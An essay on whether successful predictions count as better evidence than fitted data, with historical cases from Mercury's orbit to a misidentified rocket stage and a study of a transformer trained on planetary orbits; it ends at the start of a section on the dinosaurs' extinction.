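The dispute grew out of an older one about whether scientists should accept theories about things nobody can observe. In 1749 David Hartley proposed that an unobservable fluid in the brain and nerves transmits vibrations, and he used this theory to explain sleep, memory, taste and paralysis. His critics replied that anyone willing to make enough adjustments could also reconcile Ptolemy's astronomy with all the known facts.

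In 1819 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with an essay on the wave theory of light. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but another scientist, Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot. William Whewell and John Herschel concluded that successful predictions distinguish good hypotheses from ones like Hartley's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell thought that luck could not explain such a surprising success, so the theory had to be true.

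John Stuart Mill answered in 1843 that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to make much of them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science*, Mill refused to accept that accounting for the known facts made the wave theory even probable, since he thought other hypotheses might account for them equally well. A successful prediction doesn't remove that worry, because a rival theory nobody has thought of might also imply the bright spot.

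In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, while someone who proposes it afterwards may have no reason except that it fits. The earlier hypothesis therefore tends to have more support, but only because of that extra reason, so a lucky guess gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

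The philosopher Colin Howson put a similar argument in terms of probability. Suppose theories A and B each have a 20% chance of being true. A implies that a measurement will give 7. B contains an adjustable number with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives 7. The measurement gives 7, and B's supporters set their number to match. Before the measurement, that version of B had a 2% chance of being true, so A is still ten times as probable, although both now fit perfectly. A would have the same lead if its author had proposed it after the measurement, provided it had no adjustable number and was just as plausible on other grounds.

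### Mercury's orbit and two kinds of novelty

Predictivists can avoid some of these objections by defining "new result" more carefully. Philosophers call a result *temporally novel* if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory, and *use-novel* if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory, whether or not anyone knew it.

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, and Newton's theory could not account for about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for more than fifty years when Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it, so the result was not temporally novel. But Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that Einstein hadn't used Mercury's motion to construct his theory, which would make the result use-novel. The bending of starlight by the Sun, which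 astronomers first measured in 1919, was novel in both senses.

Most philosophers now prefer use-novelty, which counts a result as novel if scientists did not use it to build the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that any benefit of prediction will also be present when scientists already knew the data but did not use them in this way. The temporal definition, which counts a result as novel only if it was unknown when the theory was proposed, implies that Mercury's orbit would be better evidence for relativity if astronomers had measured it later, which is hard to believe.

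But use-novelty is hard to establish. John Earman and Clark Glymour disputed Zahar's account of Einstein. A theorist who knows a result may also tailor a theory to it without realizing. Barnes adds that scientists would need to know the theorist's private intentions, which historians may uncover only after the scientific argument is over. Many philosophers find it absurd that a theory's support should depend on its author's biography.

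In his later work, John Worrall asks whether a theorist *needed* the result to construct the theory, regardless of whether the theorist actually used it. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern is evidence for the calculated wavelength only if there is other evidence that light is a wave. Once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, though, the theory also implies what pattern a single slit will produce, and finding that pattern supports the wave theory itself.

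Mercury's orbit is good evidence for general relativity by Worrall's standard because the theory has no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to produce the 43 arcseconds. A physicist can check this from the equations without reading Einstein's letters.

### When fitted data are good evidence

Some philosophers have held that data can never support a theory built to fit them. Ronald Giere argued that such data had no chance of refuting the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Howson's counterexample, an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white tickets.

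Suppose a woman draws a ticket from an urn, notes its colour and puts it back, 1,000 times. She gets 600 black tickets and proposes that between 57% and 63% of the tickets in the urn are black. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so her range extends two standard errors either side of 60%. The data support her hypothesis very well, even though she built it entirely from them.

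Mayo identified the mistake in Giere's argument. The woman would have proposed a range that fitted whatever she drew, but it doesn't follow that this particular range would have fitted if it were false. If only 40% of the tickets were black, she would almost never draw 600 black ones.

Howson's example depends on already knowing how the draws work. If somebody was adding black tickets during the draws, the range inferred from them might be badly wrong. Astronomers similarly rely on the law of gravity when they fit the six numbers that describe an asteroid's orbit to all their measurements. They have good independent evidence for that law, so the fitted orbit is well supported before it has predicted anything. Later sightings test whether they have left out a force or underestimated their errors.

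### Strong and weak predictivism

*Strong predictivism* holds that predicting a result is in itself better evidence for a theory than fitting it afterwards. On this view, if two scientists had the same theory and the same data, but only one had predicted the data, the theory would have more support when held by that scientist. *Weak predictivism* holds that prediction is a sign of something else that counts in a theory's favour, such as simplicity or a reliable method of discovery. Anyone who could examine that other thing directly would not need to consider whether the data were predicted.

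Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, alters her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the results she already has. If prediction had no special value, her lie would be about something incidental, but most people think it is closer to faking an experiment. A weak predictivist can explain this reaction. Her colleagues treat successful prediction as a sign of a good theory, and she has faked that sign, even though her theory fits the data as well as it seems to.

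Few philosophers object to weak predictivism. Roger White calls it uncontroversial but also defends the strong version. He argues that even scientists who have all the available evidence can't be certain how reliable their instruments and reasoning are, so a successful prediction always gives them a little more evidence of that reliability. This narrows the gap between the two views, because prediction is still valuable as a sign of reliability, though one that nobody can fully replace.

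### Ninety-nine coin tosses

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) contains the best-known argument for weak predictivism. A man watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, which land in no obvious pattern. He then reads back the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In another version, a man predicts all 100 results in writing before the first toss. His first 99 predictions turn out to be correct, and his prediction for the 100th toss is also heads.

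Both men have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 results support it. But people who heard the story told Maher they would give the man who watched the tosses about a 50% chance of being right about the last toss, and the man who predicted them a chance close to 100%.

The explanation is that the predictor has probably found some way of foretelling the tosses. Let r be the probability that a man's method is reliable, and assume for simplicity that an unreliable method is no better than guessing. Then

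P(he is right about the 100th toss) = r + (1 − r)/2.

Suppose we start by assuming a one-in-a-trillion chance that anyone can foretell coin tosses. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. After 99 correct predictions, the odds that the predictor has a reliable method are therefore about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1, and r is almost exactly 1. The man who watched the tosses needed no skill to read back the results, so for him r is still one in a trillion and his chance of being right is 50%.

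Maher proves a general version of this result, but only under stated assumptions. Prediction adds nothing if we already know whether the method is reliable. It can even count against a hypothesis if the set-up is perverse. For example, an experimenter might toss the coin 100 times in private and show a subject the first 99 results only when the last toss was heads.

Maher's scientific example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight and predicted the properties of three unknown elements that would fill gaps in the pattern. Chemists were sceptical, as some had been in 1866, when John Newlands presented such a pattern and someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. After others discovered gallium and then scandium, which matched two of Mendeleev's descriptions, chemists began to expect the third element,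 germanium. Maher points out that an increase from 62 known elements to 64 is far too small to explain this change of attitude. He thinks chemists had learned that looking for patterns among the elements worked.

### The reply from patterns

Marc Lange changed one detail of the coin story so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. If one man predicted the tosses, another only watched them, and both expect the alternation to continue, most people will find the two men about equally believable.

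Lange concludes that the important factor is the kind of hypothesis each situation tends to produce. A random-looking list of tosses is an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of unconnected statements in which evidence for one doesn't support the others. We therefore learn nothing about the 100th entry by finding that the first 99 are correct. But if someone wrote the list in advance and got 99 right, there is probably some connection between the entries that we haven't noticed. In the alternating sequence, the connection is obvious, so we don't need the predictor's success to reveal it.

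Fitting a theory to awkward facts often produces an arbitrary conjunction of claims. Barnes gives the example of someone who believes that all bread is nourishing, then learns that bread from one region of France is poisonous. He changes his theory to "all bread is nourishing, except bread from that region". The new theory fits everything known so far, but the evidence that other bread is nourishing has no bearing on the exception.

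Maher's calculation still holds for random-looking tosses, but Lange's reply shows that the value of a prediction depends on how much the observer can tell about how the theory was built. Observers who can tell that a theory is a patchwork can reject it for that reason. Otherwise, they have to judge it by its successes.

### How a closer fit can predict worse

The most practical reason to distrust a theory fitted to known results is *overfitting*, which means matching the theory to random errors in the data as well as to the pattern behind them. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that such fitting, which they call accommodation, is a poor method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting.

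Suppose a cart rolls at a steady 10 metres per second, and an observer measures its distance every second with errors of up to a metre. One modeller fits a straight line to the first five measurements. Another fits a fourth-degree polynomial, which is flexible enough to pass through all five points.

| Seconds | Measured distance (m) | Straight line | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10.6 | 11 |
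| 2 | 19 | 20.3 | 19 |
| 3 | 31 | 30.0 | 31 |
| 4 | 40 | 39.7 | 40 |
| 5 | 49 | 49.4 | 49 |
| 6 (new) | 61 | 59.1 | 71 |
| 7 (new) | 69 | 68.8 | 129 |

The flexible curve fits the first five measurements perfectly, while the line misses them by up to 1.3 metres. But the curve also fits the measurement errors, as if they were part of the cart's motion. By the seventh second, the curve is off by 60 metres and the line by only 0.2 metres.

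A reader who knows both formulas can spot the problem without waiting for new data. Hitchcock and Sober use a measure that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised in the 1970s to estimate how accurately a type of curve will predict:

score = ln P(data | best-fitting curve of that type) − k,

where k is how many numbers the modeller can adjust. A line has two and the flexible curve has five. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, the line scores −3.55 and the flexible curve −5, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The line's higher score means that it should predict better.

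Hitchcock and Sober then compare two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, whereas Annie Accommodator builds hers after seeing all of it. If we can examine both theories and calculate their scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. Annie may do better, because she used more data. If both women fit a straight line to the cart's motion, Annie's seven measurements give its speed with a standard error of 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.32 for Penny's five. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the women built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

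Douglas and Magnus think this makes prediction look less necessary than it is. Akaike's measure works only under certain assumptions, and it is easier to apply to curve fitting than to large theories whose adjustable parts are hard to count. Scientists never know everything about their own theories, so a successful prediction can reassure them as well as outsiders.

### Whether scientists give predictions extra credit

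The historian Stephen Brush examined whether scientists give more weight to new predictions. He found that they did not in several episodes from physics, including the bending of starlight, Alfvén's theories of charged gas in space and the revival of the big bang theory. Newspapers made the 1919 measurement of starlight famous, but Brush found that most physicists gave it no more weight than Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades.

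In chemistry, by contrast, Brush concluded that Mendeleev's successful predictions did help persuade chemists, although Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute this. Worrall also questions the traditional story about Fresnel. In his account, the judges paid more attention to Fresnel's explanation of the already known light patterns at the edge of a shadow than to the surprising bright spot.

These studies draw on what a few prominent scientists wrote. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler asked 492 scientists and 86 philosophers of science whether a predicted result or one fitted afterwards is better evidence for a theory.

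| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena the theory correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Known phenomena the theory explains | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |

The majority among natural scientists is small. With 214 respondents, the margin of error is nearly seven percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below half. The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in such questions, and what scientists say about evidence may differ from how they judge a real theory. Still, the survey offers little support for settling the dispute by expert agreement, since none of the three groups is close to a consensus.

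### Two recent challenges

Syrjänen (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that predicting a result is at best modestly better than fitting it afterwards, and only in limited circumstances. He accepts that overfitting and similar faults are real, but argues that prediction has its own problems and that scientists can often make up for a lack of predictions by fitting more data.

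He also challenges Whewell's claim that a surprising success can't be chance. Many scientists compete to make successful predictions, and over a long period some will succeed without having found the truth. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will get all ten right. Anyone who heard only about the winner would be far too impressed, so it makes sense to ask for the full predictive record, including other people's failed attempts. The objection is much weaker against a success as improbable as 99 correct tosses.

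Syrjänen would judge a theory by what follows from it, regardless of when anyone learned the result. He proposes four "predictive virtues": veridicality, specificity, scope and counterfactual depth. Roughly, a good theory has true and precise consequences over a wide range of cases, including what would have happened if conditions had been different. This standard gives general relativity credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, but outsiders would need an expert to tell them which results follow from a theory and which depend on added assumptions.

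Dellsén argues that fitting a theory to existing data has an advantage. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to manipulate or invent data that match it. One who starts from existing data can change the theory instead, so the data are less likely to be doctored and therefore support the theory better. For example, nobody can reasonably accuse climate scientists of faking old temperature records to match a model that they later adjusted to fit those records. This advantage is compatible with weak predictivism, because prediction still protects against a theory doctored to fit the data. The advantage largely disappears when someone with no stake in the prediction makes the measurements.

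### Forecasts and held-out data

Scientists can check for overfitting without waiting for future results by setting some data aside, building the theory from the rest, and seeing how well it matches the part they held out. If the second modeller of the cart had held out the fifth measurement and drawn a flexible curve through the first four, the curve would have predicted a distance of 39 metres after five seconds. A straight line fitted to the same four points would have predicted 50 metres, and the measured distance was 49.

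A result is "use-novel" if it was not used to build the theory it tests, even if it already existed. A measurement held out when a theory is fitted is use-novel. So are the 2016 telescope images in which astronomers looked for the asteroid 2024 YR4, because they had calculated its orbit without them. Such results can test a theory as severely as a forecast can.

Outsiders have to trust that the modeller didn't use the held-out data. A modeller who tries twenty formulas, checks each against the same held-out measurements and reports only the best has in effect fitted those measurements too. An independent organizer can prevent this by keeping the data secret until each modeller has submitted a single model. A dated copy of a forecast is enough to show that the forecaster hadn't seen the result.

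Forecasts are most valuable to outsiders when a theory has many adjustable parts and they can't see how scientists chose them. Climate models are one such case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue that predictivism fails for these models, while Mathias Frisch thinks weak predictivism holds. Forecasts add less reassurance for asteroid orbits, since astronomers adjust only a few numbers and publish their methods.

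An investor choosing between two advisers can't see how either arrived at an explanation of the market, so she has good reason to prefer the one who gave his five years ago, before the results were known. She should also find out how many other forecasts he made then, and how many other advisers were making forecasts.

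## Accurate forecasts from wrong or incomplete theories

An investor who picks the adviser whose forecasts are five years old can be fairly sure that he didn't fit his explanation to the results, but the explanation could still be false. Scientists have sometimes made accurate predictions from theories that later turned out to be false or to leave out something important.

### The Titius-Bode rule

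In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius published a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it widely known from 1772. In astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 on its own.

| Body | Discovered | Rule (AU) | Actual distance (AU) |
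|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | ancient | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | ancient | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | ancient | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | ancient | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | ancient | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Titius fitted the rule to the six planets he knew, leaving a gap at 2.8 AU between Mars and Jupiter. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus within about 2% of the next distance in the series. According to the forum post *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?*, this caused great excitement about the planet supposed to fill the gap. Several astronomers were organizing a search for it when Giuseppe Piazzi, who was compiling a star catalogue in Sicily, came across Ceres on 1 January 1801.

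The rule's successes with Uranus and Ceres look hard to explain as luck. Each known planet was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before it. If Uranus could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 times as far out as Saturn, a random guess in that range would have come as close as the rule did about 4% of the time. A random guess between Mars and Jupiter would have come as close to Ceres as the rule did less than 2% of the time. The chance of both guesses coming that close is about 1 in 1,500.

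People had been looking for patterns in the planets' distances from the Sun long before the Titius–Bode rule. Johannes Kepler matched the distances to five nested regular solids in 1596, and most of the other attempts are forgotten. It is also generous to count Ceres as a success for the rule, which predicted a planet at 2.8 AU. By 1807 astronomers had found three more small bodies in the same gap, and one of them, Vesta, is at 2.36 AU. The rule's distance for Neptune, which was discovered later, was 29% too large.

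The rule was roughly right that the gaps between planets grow in proportion to distance. In 1998 Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems, rejected those with planets too close together, and found that the rest fitted rules of this type about as well as the real solar system does. Planets that orbit too near each other don't keep their orbits for long, so those that remain tend to be regularly spaced. The rule's numbers, 0.4, 0.3 and 2, have no special significance.

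### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravity. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and worked out where that planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from the position Le Verrier had predicted.

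Both men had used the Titius-Bode rule to choose a starting value for the planet's distance. They later reduced it, but their final orbits still had average distances of 36 and 37 AU, instead of 30. Le Verrier also estimated the planet's mass at about twice its true value. Only the predicted position was accurate, though Alai counts Neptune's mass as a successful prediction too.

Le Verrier and Adams could get Neptune's direction right with the wrong distance because a heavier planet farther away pulls about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in about 1822. Neptune's gravity pulled Uranus forward until then and held it back afterwards, so astronomers could infer the unseen planet's direction from the date of the change. The prediction therefore depended on Newton's law and on the planet's existence, but hardly at all on Titius's formula.

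In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which he put at about 38 arcseconds per century (the modern figure is 43). He proposed that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to him that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and calculated an orbital period of just under 20 days for the supposed planet, which became known as Vulcan.

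Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer who had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the time, said he had seen no such spot. Le Verrier forecast that Vulcan might cross the Sun in March 1877, but observers didn't see it. A few people reported seeing Vulcan during eclipses, but nobody could repeat their observations, and the planet doesn't exist.

The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit came from Newton's law itself. In Einstein's theory, an orbit turns during each revolution by an extra angle of

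6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. Over a century this comes to 43 arcseconds for Mercury but only about 0.002 for Uranus, roughly 18,000 times less. Newton's law was slightly wrong in both cases, but no astronomer in 1846 could have detected the error at Uranus.

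Le Verrier's success with Neptune therefore tested Newton's law far from the Sun, where it is extremely accurate. A citizen in 1860 who knew of that success would have had good reason to take Vulcan seriously, but the planet does not exist. Further predictions corrected the mistake, because observers looked for Vulcan where it was predicted to be and did not find it.

### Embryos and hydrogen

In the early nineteenth century, the German anatomist J. F. Meckel thought that the embryos of "higher" animals pass through the adult forms of "lower" ones. He therefore predicted that mammal embryos would have gill slits at the stage when they resembled fish. In 1825, Martin Rathke found such slits in the necks of pig embryos.

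Meckel's theory was still wrong. Karl Ernst von Baer soon argued that the embryos of all vertebrates start out alike and become more different as they grow, and that they never resemble the adults of other species. The tissue around a mammal's slits forms parts of the jaw, ear and throat, and the slits never become gills. Meckel's prediction needed only the assumption that mammals and fish share an early body plan, so Vickers can treat it as a success that didn't depend on the mistaken part of the theory.

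Arnold Sommerfeld's work on hydrogen is a more difficult case. Hydrogen gives off light at certain wavelengths, and under close examination some of these turn out to be two or more wavelengths very close together. Physicists call this the fine structure. In 1916 Sommerfeld explained it by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus in an ellipse, and by applying Einstein's theory of relativity to its motion. To a good approximation, he found that the electron's energy is

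E = −(13.6 eV/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)].

Here eV is the electronvolt, a small unit of energy, and α is a constant of about 1/137. The whole number n gives the main energy level, and k, which runs from 1 to n, gives the shape of the ellipse. At n = 2 the formula implies two energies that differ by 0.000045 eV, about 1/42,000 of the energy carried by hydrogen's red light. Later that year, Friedrich Paschen's measurements of ionized helium, to which the same theory applies, agreed with Sommerfeld's formula.

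Physicists now know that electrons don't travel in ellipses, and that they have *spin*, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld's theory left out. Spin affects the fine structure. Yet Paul Dirac's 1928 theory, which included spin, gave the same energies as Sommerfeld's.

Sommerfeld made two errors that cancelled: he used elliptical orbits and left out spin. If a physicist replaces the ellipses with waves, as modern quantum theory requires, but still leaves out spin, the gap at n = 2 comes out 8/3 times too large. Adding spin brings it back to Sommerfeld's value. His success also depended on ideas that physicists still accept, including relativity, the electrical attraction between electron and nucleus, and the restriction to whole numbers. But nobody in 1916 could have separated these from the ellipses, because Sommerfeld derived the formula from the ellipses.

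But Sommerfeld's theory could not explain how the spectral lines of many atoms split in a magnetic field, and this problem helped lead physicists to propose spin in 1925. Even Dirac's energies are not quite exact. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that two states of hydrogen that Dirac had given the same energy differ by about a tenth of the energy difference Sommerfeld calculated.

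### The misidentified rocket stage

In *Pseudo-MPEC for 2014-065B = NORAD 40284 = Chang'e 5-T1 booster*, Gray (2022) forecast that an old rocket stage would hit the far side of the Moon on 4 March 2022 at 12:25:23 UTC. The predicted impact point was at latitude 5.36° north and longitude 234.93° east, inside the large crater Hertzsprung. Gravity accounted for nearly all of the stage's motion, and leaving out the bulge at the Earth's equator would have moved the predicted impact point by about 170 km. The pressure of sunlight was harder to allow for, so Gray thought he might be wrong by a few kilometres.

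Gray also said at first that the stage came from the SpaceX rocket that launched DSCOVR, an American satellite, in February 2015. In Project Pluto's *Corrected identification of object about to hit the moon* (2022), he explains the mistake. An asteroid survey had found the object a month after the launch. It was about as bright as he expected, and its orbit showed that it had passed the Moon two days after DSCOVR took off. Gray and others accepted the identification for seven years.

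On 12 February 2022 Jon Giorgini of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory pointed out to Gray that DSCOVR itself had not gone near the Moon. Gray then traced the object's orbit further back, to October 2014, and found that it matched the launch of the Chinese lunar mission Chang'e 5-T1 in time and direction. Kelley (2022), in *UArizona students confirm errant rocket's Chinese origin, track lunar collision course*, reports that a University of Arizona team confirmed the Chinese origin after finding that the object's composition resembled that of Chinese boosters.

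None of this changed the impact forecast. Gray had worked out the push of sunlight from the object's past motion, not from the design of a SpaceX rocket, so the calculation did not depend on who had launched it. If O is the orbit, including the effect of sunlight, then

P(impact at the forecast point, given O and a SpaceX rocket) = P(impact at the forecast point, given O and a Chinese rocket).

The Bayes factor between the two identifications is therefore 1, so the forecast's accuracy provided no evidence about whose rocket it was.

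Images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter show a new double crater that appeared between 28 February and 21 May. It is in Hertzsprung, as forecast, according to Space.com's *Rogue rocket's moon crash site spotted by NASA probe (photos)* (2022). Anjum gives the widths of its two parts as about 18 and 16 metres. Researchers have suggested that the rocket stage had a heavy mass at each end.

Gray had hoped that scientists could use the known mass of an empty SpaceX stage to learn how a crater's size depends on the energy of the impact. Because of the misidentification, they would have used the wrong mass. Another expert's question revealed the mistake, which the successful forecast would not have done.

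### A neural network that predicted orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a computer model that predicts orbits very accurately must have learned the law behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting their star according to Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones.

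The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, to give the force on each planet instead of its position. When they supplied 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the network's values for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they took five samples of the network's answers and used a program to search for the formula behind each sample. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which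 doesn't involve distance.

For comparison, they gave a much simpler method the planets' masses, velocities and relative positions. The same program then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. This shows that the task was possible, but the simpler method was given information that the network had to infer.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks may instead learn little more than they need to make their predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until the networks almost always proposed legal ones. When a network was trained further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board usually had the same legal moves as the real one.

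Two later papers challenge the result for orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and looked for a weighted sum of its internal signals that matched the force. The sum's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 for a network that had received the extra training and 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw positions. The formula they extracted contained a 1/r² term and another term that isn't in Newton's law.

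This is good evidence that the network contained information about forces, but weaker evidence that it used that information to make its predictions, since an outside program may be able to extract a quantity that the predictions don't depend on. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection to such methods.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use.

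| Past positions available | Match to the forces | Match to the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The figures are the share of the variation that Liu and colleagues could recover from the networks' internal signals. Networks that could use only two positions calculated forces, much as Newton did, while those that could use a hundred fitted an ellipse and followed it, more like Kepler. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted better because an error in any one position affected them less.

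So even if Vafa and colleagues were too pessimistic about what their network had learned, greater accuracy need not indicate a deeper theory. Other tasks would show whether the network had one. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* says that a network without Newton's principle could never send a rocket to the Moon. That is probably true of a network that can only continue ellipses, since a rocket's path to the Moon isn't a single ellipse. An outsider could safely rely on such a network to predict the next position of a planet like those it was trained on, but its record on planets wouldn't show how well it could calculate a rocket's path.

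### The realist answer

Philosophers called scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least partly true, even about things nobody can see. Otherwise, they argue, the success would be a miracle. Their best example may be the theory of how electrons interact with light. According to Alai, this theory was used to calculate a small correction to the electron's magnetism, and the result agreed with experiment to about four parts in 100 million.

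Most realists now accept that such predictive success supports only the parts of a theory needed to produce it. Alai gives the example of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who calculated the speed of sound in air while believing that heat is a fluid called caloric. Laplace needed to assume that air warms up when a sound wave compresses it, but his calculation didn't depend on whether heat was a fluid.

This works well for most of the cases. The discovery of Neptune supported Newton's law, at least far from the Sun, but not Titius's formula. Rathke's discovery supported a shared body plan, and the crater in Hertzsprung supported Gray's orbit.

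But scientists often can't tell in advance which parts of a theory are needed for its predictions. Alai admits that they usually find out only when later research shows that an assumption was false, and so can't have been essential. This makes the realist's position hard to refute, because realists can say that whatever scientists later abandon was never needed. It also makes the position less useful to someone who has to decide now which parts to believe. In 1920 a well-informed physicist would probably have named the electron's elliptical orbit as an essential part of Sommerfeld's theory.

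An outsider can reduce this risk by asking experts how many different kinds of prediction depend on the same assumption. Two errors might cancel in one calculation, but they are much less likely to cancel in several unrelated ones. Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits gave the right energies but failed to predict how atoms behave in magnetic fields. Electron spin helps explain both the energies and this behavior, as well as the arrangement of the periodic table and the magnetism of iron.

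### The instrumentalist answer

Instrumentalists regard a theory as a tool for making predictions, and think accurate predictions show only that the tool works. Bas van Fraassen holds a related view. He accepts a good theory as right about everything people can observe, and takes no position on the rest. He argues that scientists throw out theories that predict badly, so the ones that remain are bound to have good records. He thinks this explains their success without appealing to a miracle or to their truth.

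Sommerfeld's formula strongly supports this caution. But van Fraassen's account explains a theory's past success better than its success with new kinds of observation. Realists can ask why a theory that survived because it predicted the planets' positions should also predict the tides.

Instrumentalists also have to decide how far to trust a theory. In 1859 Newton's law had an excellent record, and nothing in that record showed that it would fail near the Sun. Anyone who applies a theory to a new case goes beyond its record. An idea of why the theory works can help them judge whether the new case is similar enough to the old ones, as it does when they go from predicting asteroids' near misses to predicting impacts.

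The two views would have an outsider accept different claims:

| Claim | Realist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid will hit the Earth in 2050, if astronomers have forecast it from a well-tested orbit | Accept | Accept |
| Sommerfeld's formula gives hydrogen's energies to high accuracy | Accept | Accept |
| Electrons have spin | Accept, because many different predictions need it | Accept only that calculations with spin give the right results |
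| Gravity is the curvature of space and time | Accept whatever parts the successful predictions needed | Use the theory without believing or denying this |

They disagree mainly about things nobody can observe directly. Branch (2024), in *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, reports that Vickers thinks both sides have to judge a particular scientific claim in the same way, by the amount and quality of the evidence for it.

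A citizen worried about an asteroid impact in 2050 doesn't have to choose between the two views, because everyone can see an asteroid hit. The possibility that physicists will one day replace Einstein's theory of gravity is no reason to doubt the forecast. Any replacement would have to agree with the thousands of asteroid positions that astronomers have measured, and would almost certainly give nearly the same path for this asteroid, just as Einstein's theory gave nearly the same path as Newton's for Uranus.

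## Claims that no forecast can test

If astronomers forecast an impact in 2050, everyone will eventually find out whether they were right. Many other scientific claims cannot be tested this way, for instance because the event is long over or depends on details that nobody can measure. What other evidence is available depends on why forecasting fails.

### Past events and their traces

Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, wrote in 1999 that claims about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them. The philosopher Carol Cleland (2001) disagrees. In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, she argues that it is often easier to establish that something happened than to predict that it will. A volcanic eruption scatters ash, pumice and gas over a wide area, and a geologist needs only a little of this material to tell that the volcano erupted.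 To forecast the eruption, the geologist would have to know every condition it depended on. Similarly, a murderer could prevent all the traces of the crime by not firing the gun, but afterwards has to remove each fingerprint and footprint separately.

In Cleland's account, historical scientists propose several explanations for the traces they have found, then search for a "smoking gun", a new trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. One of her main examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs.

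### What killed the dinosaurs

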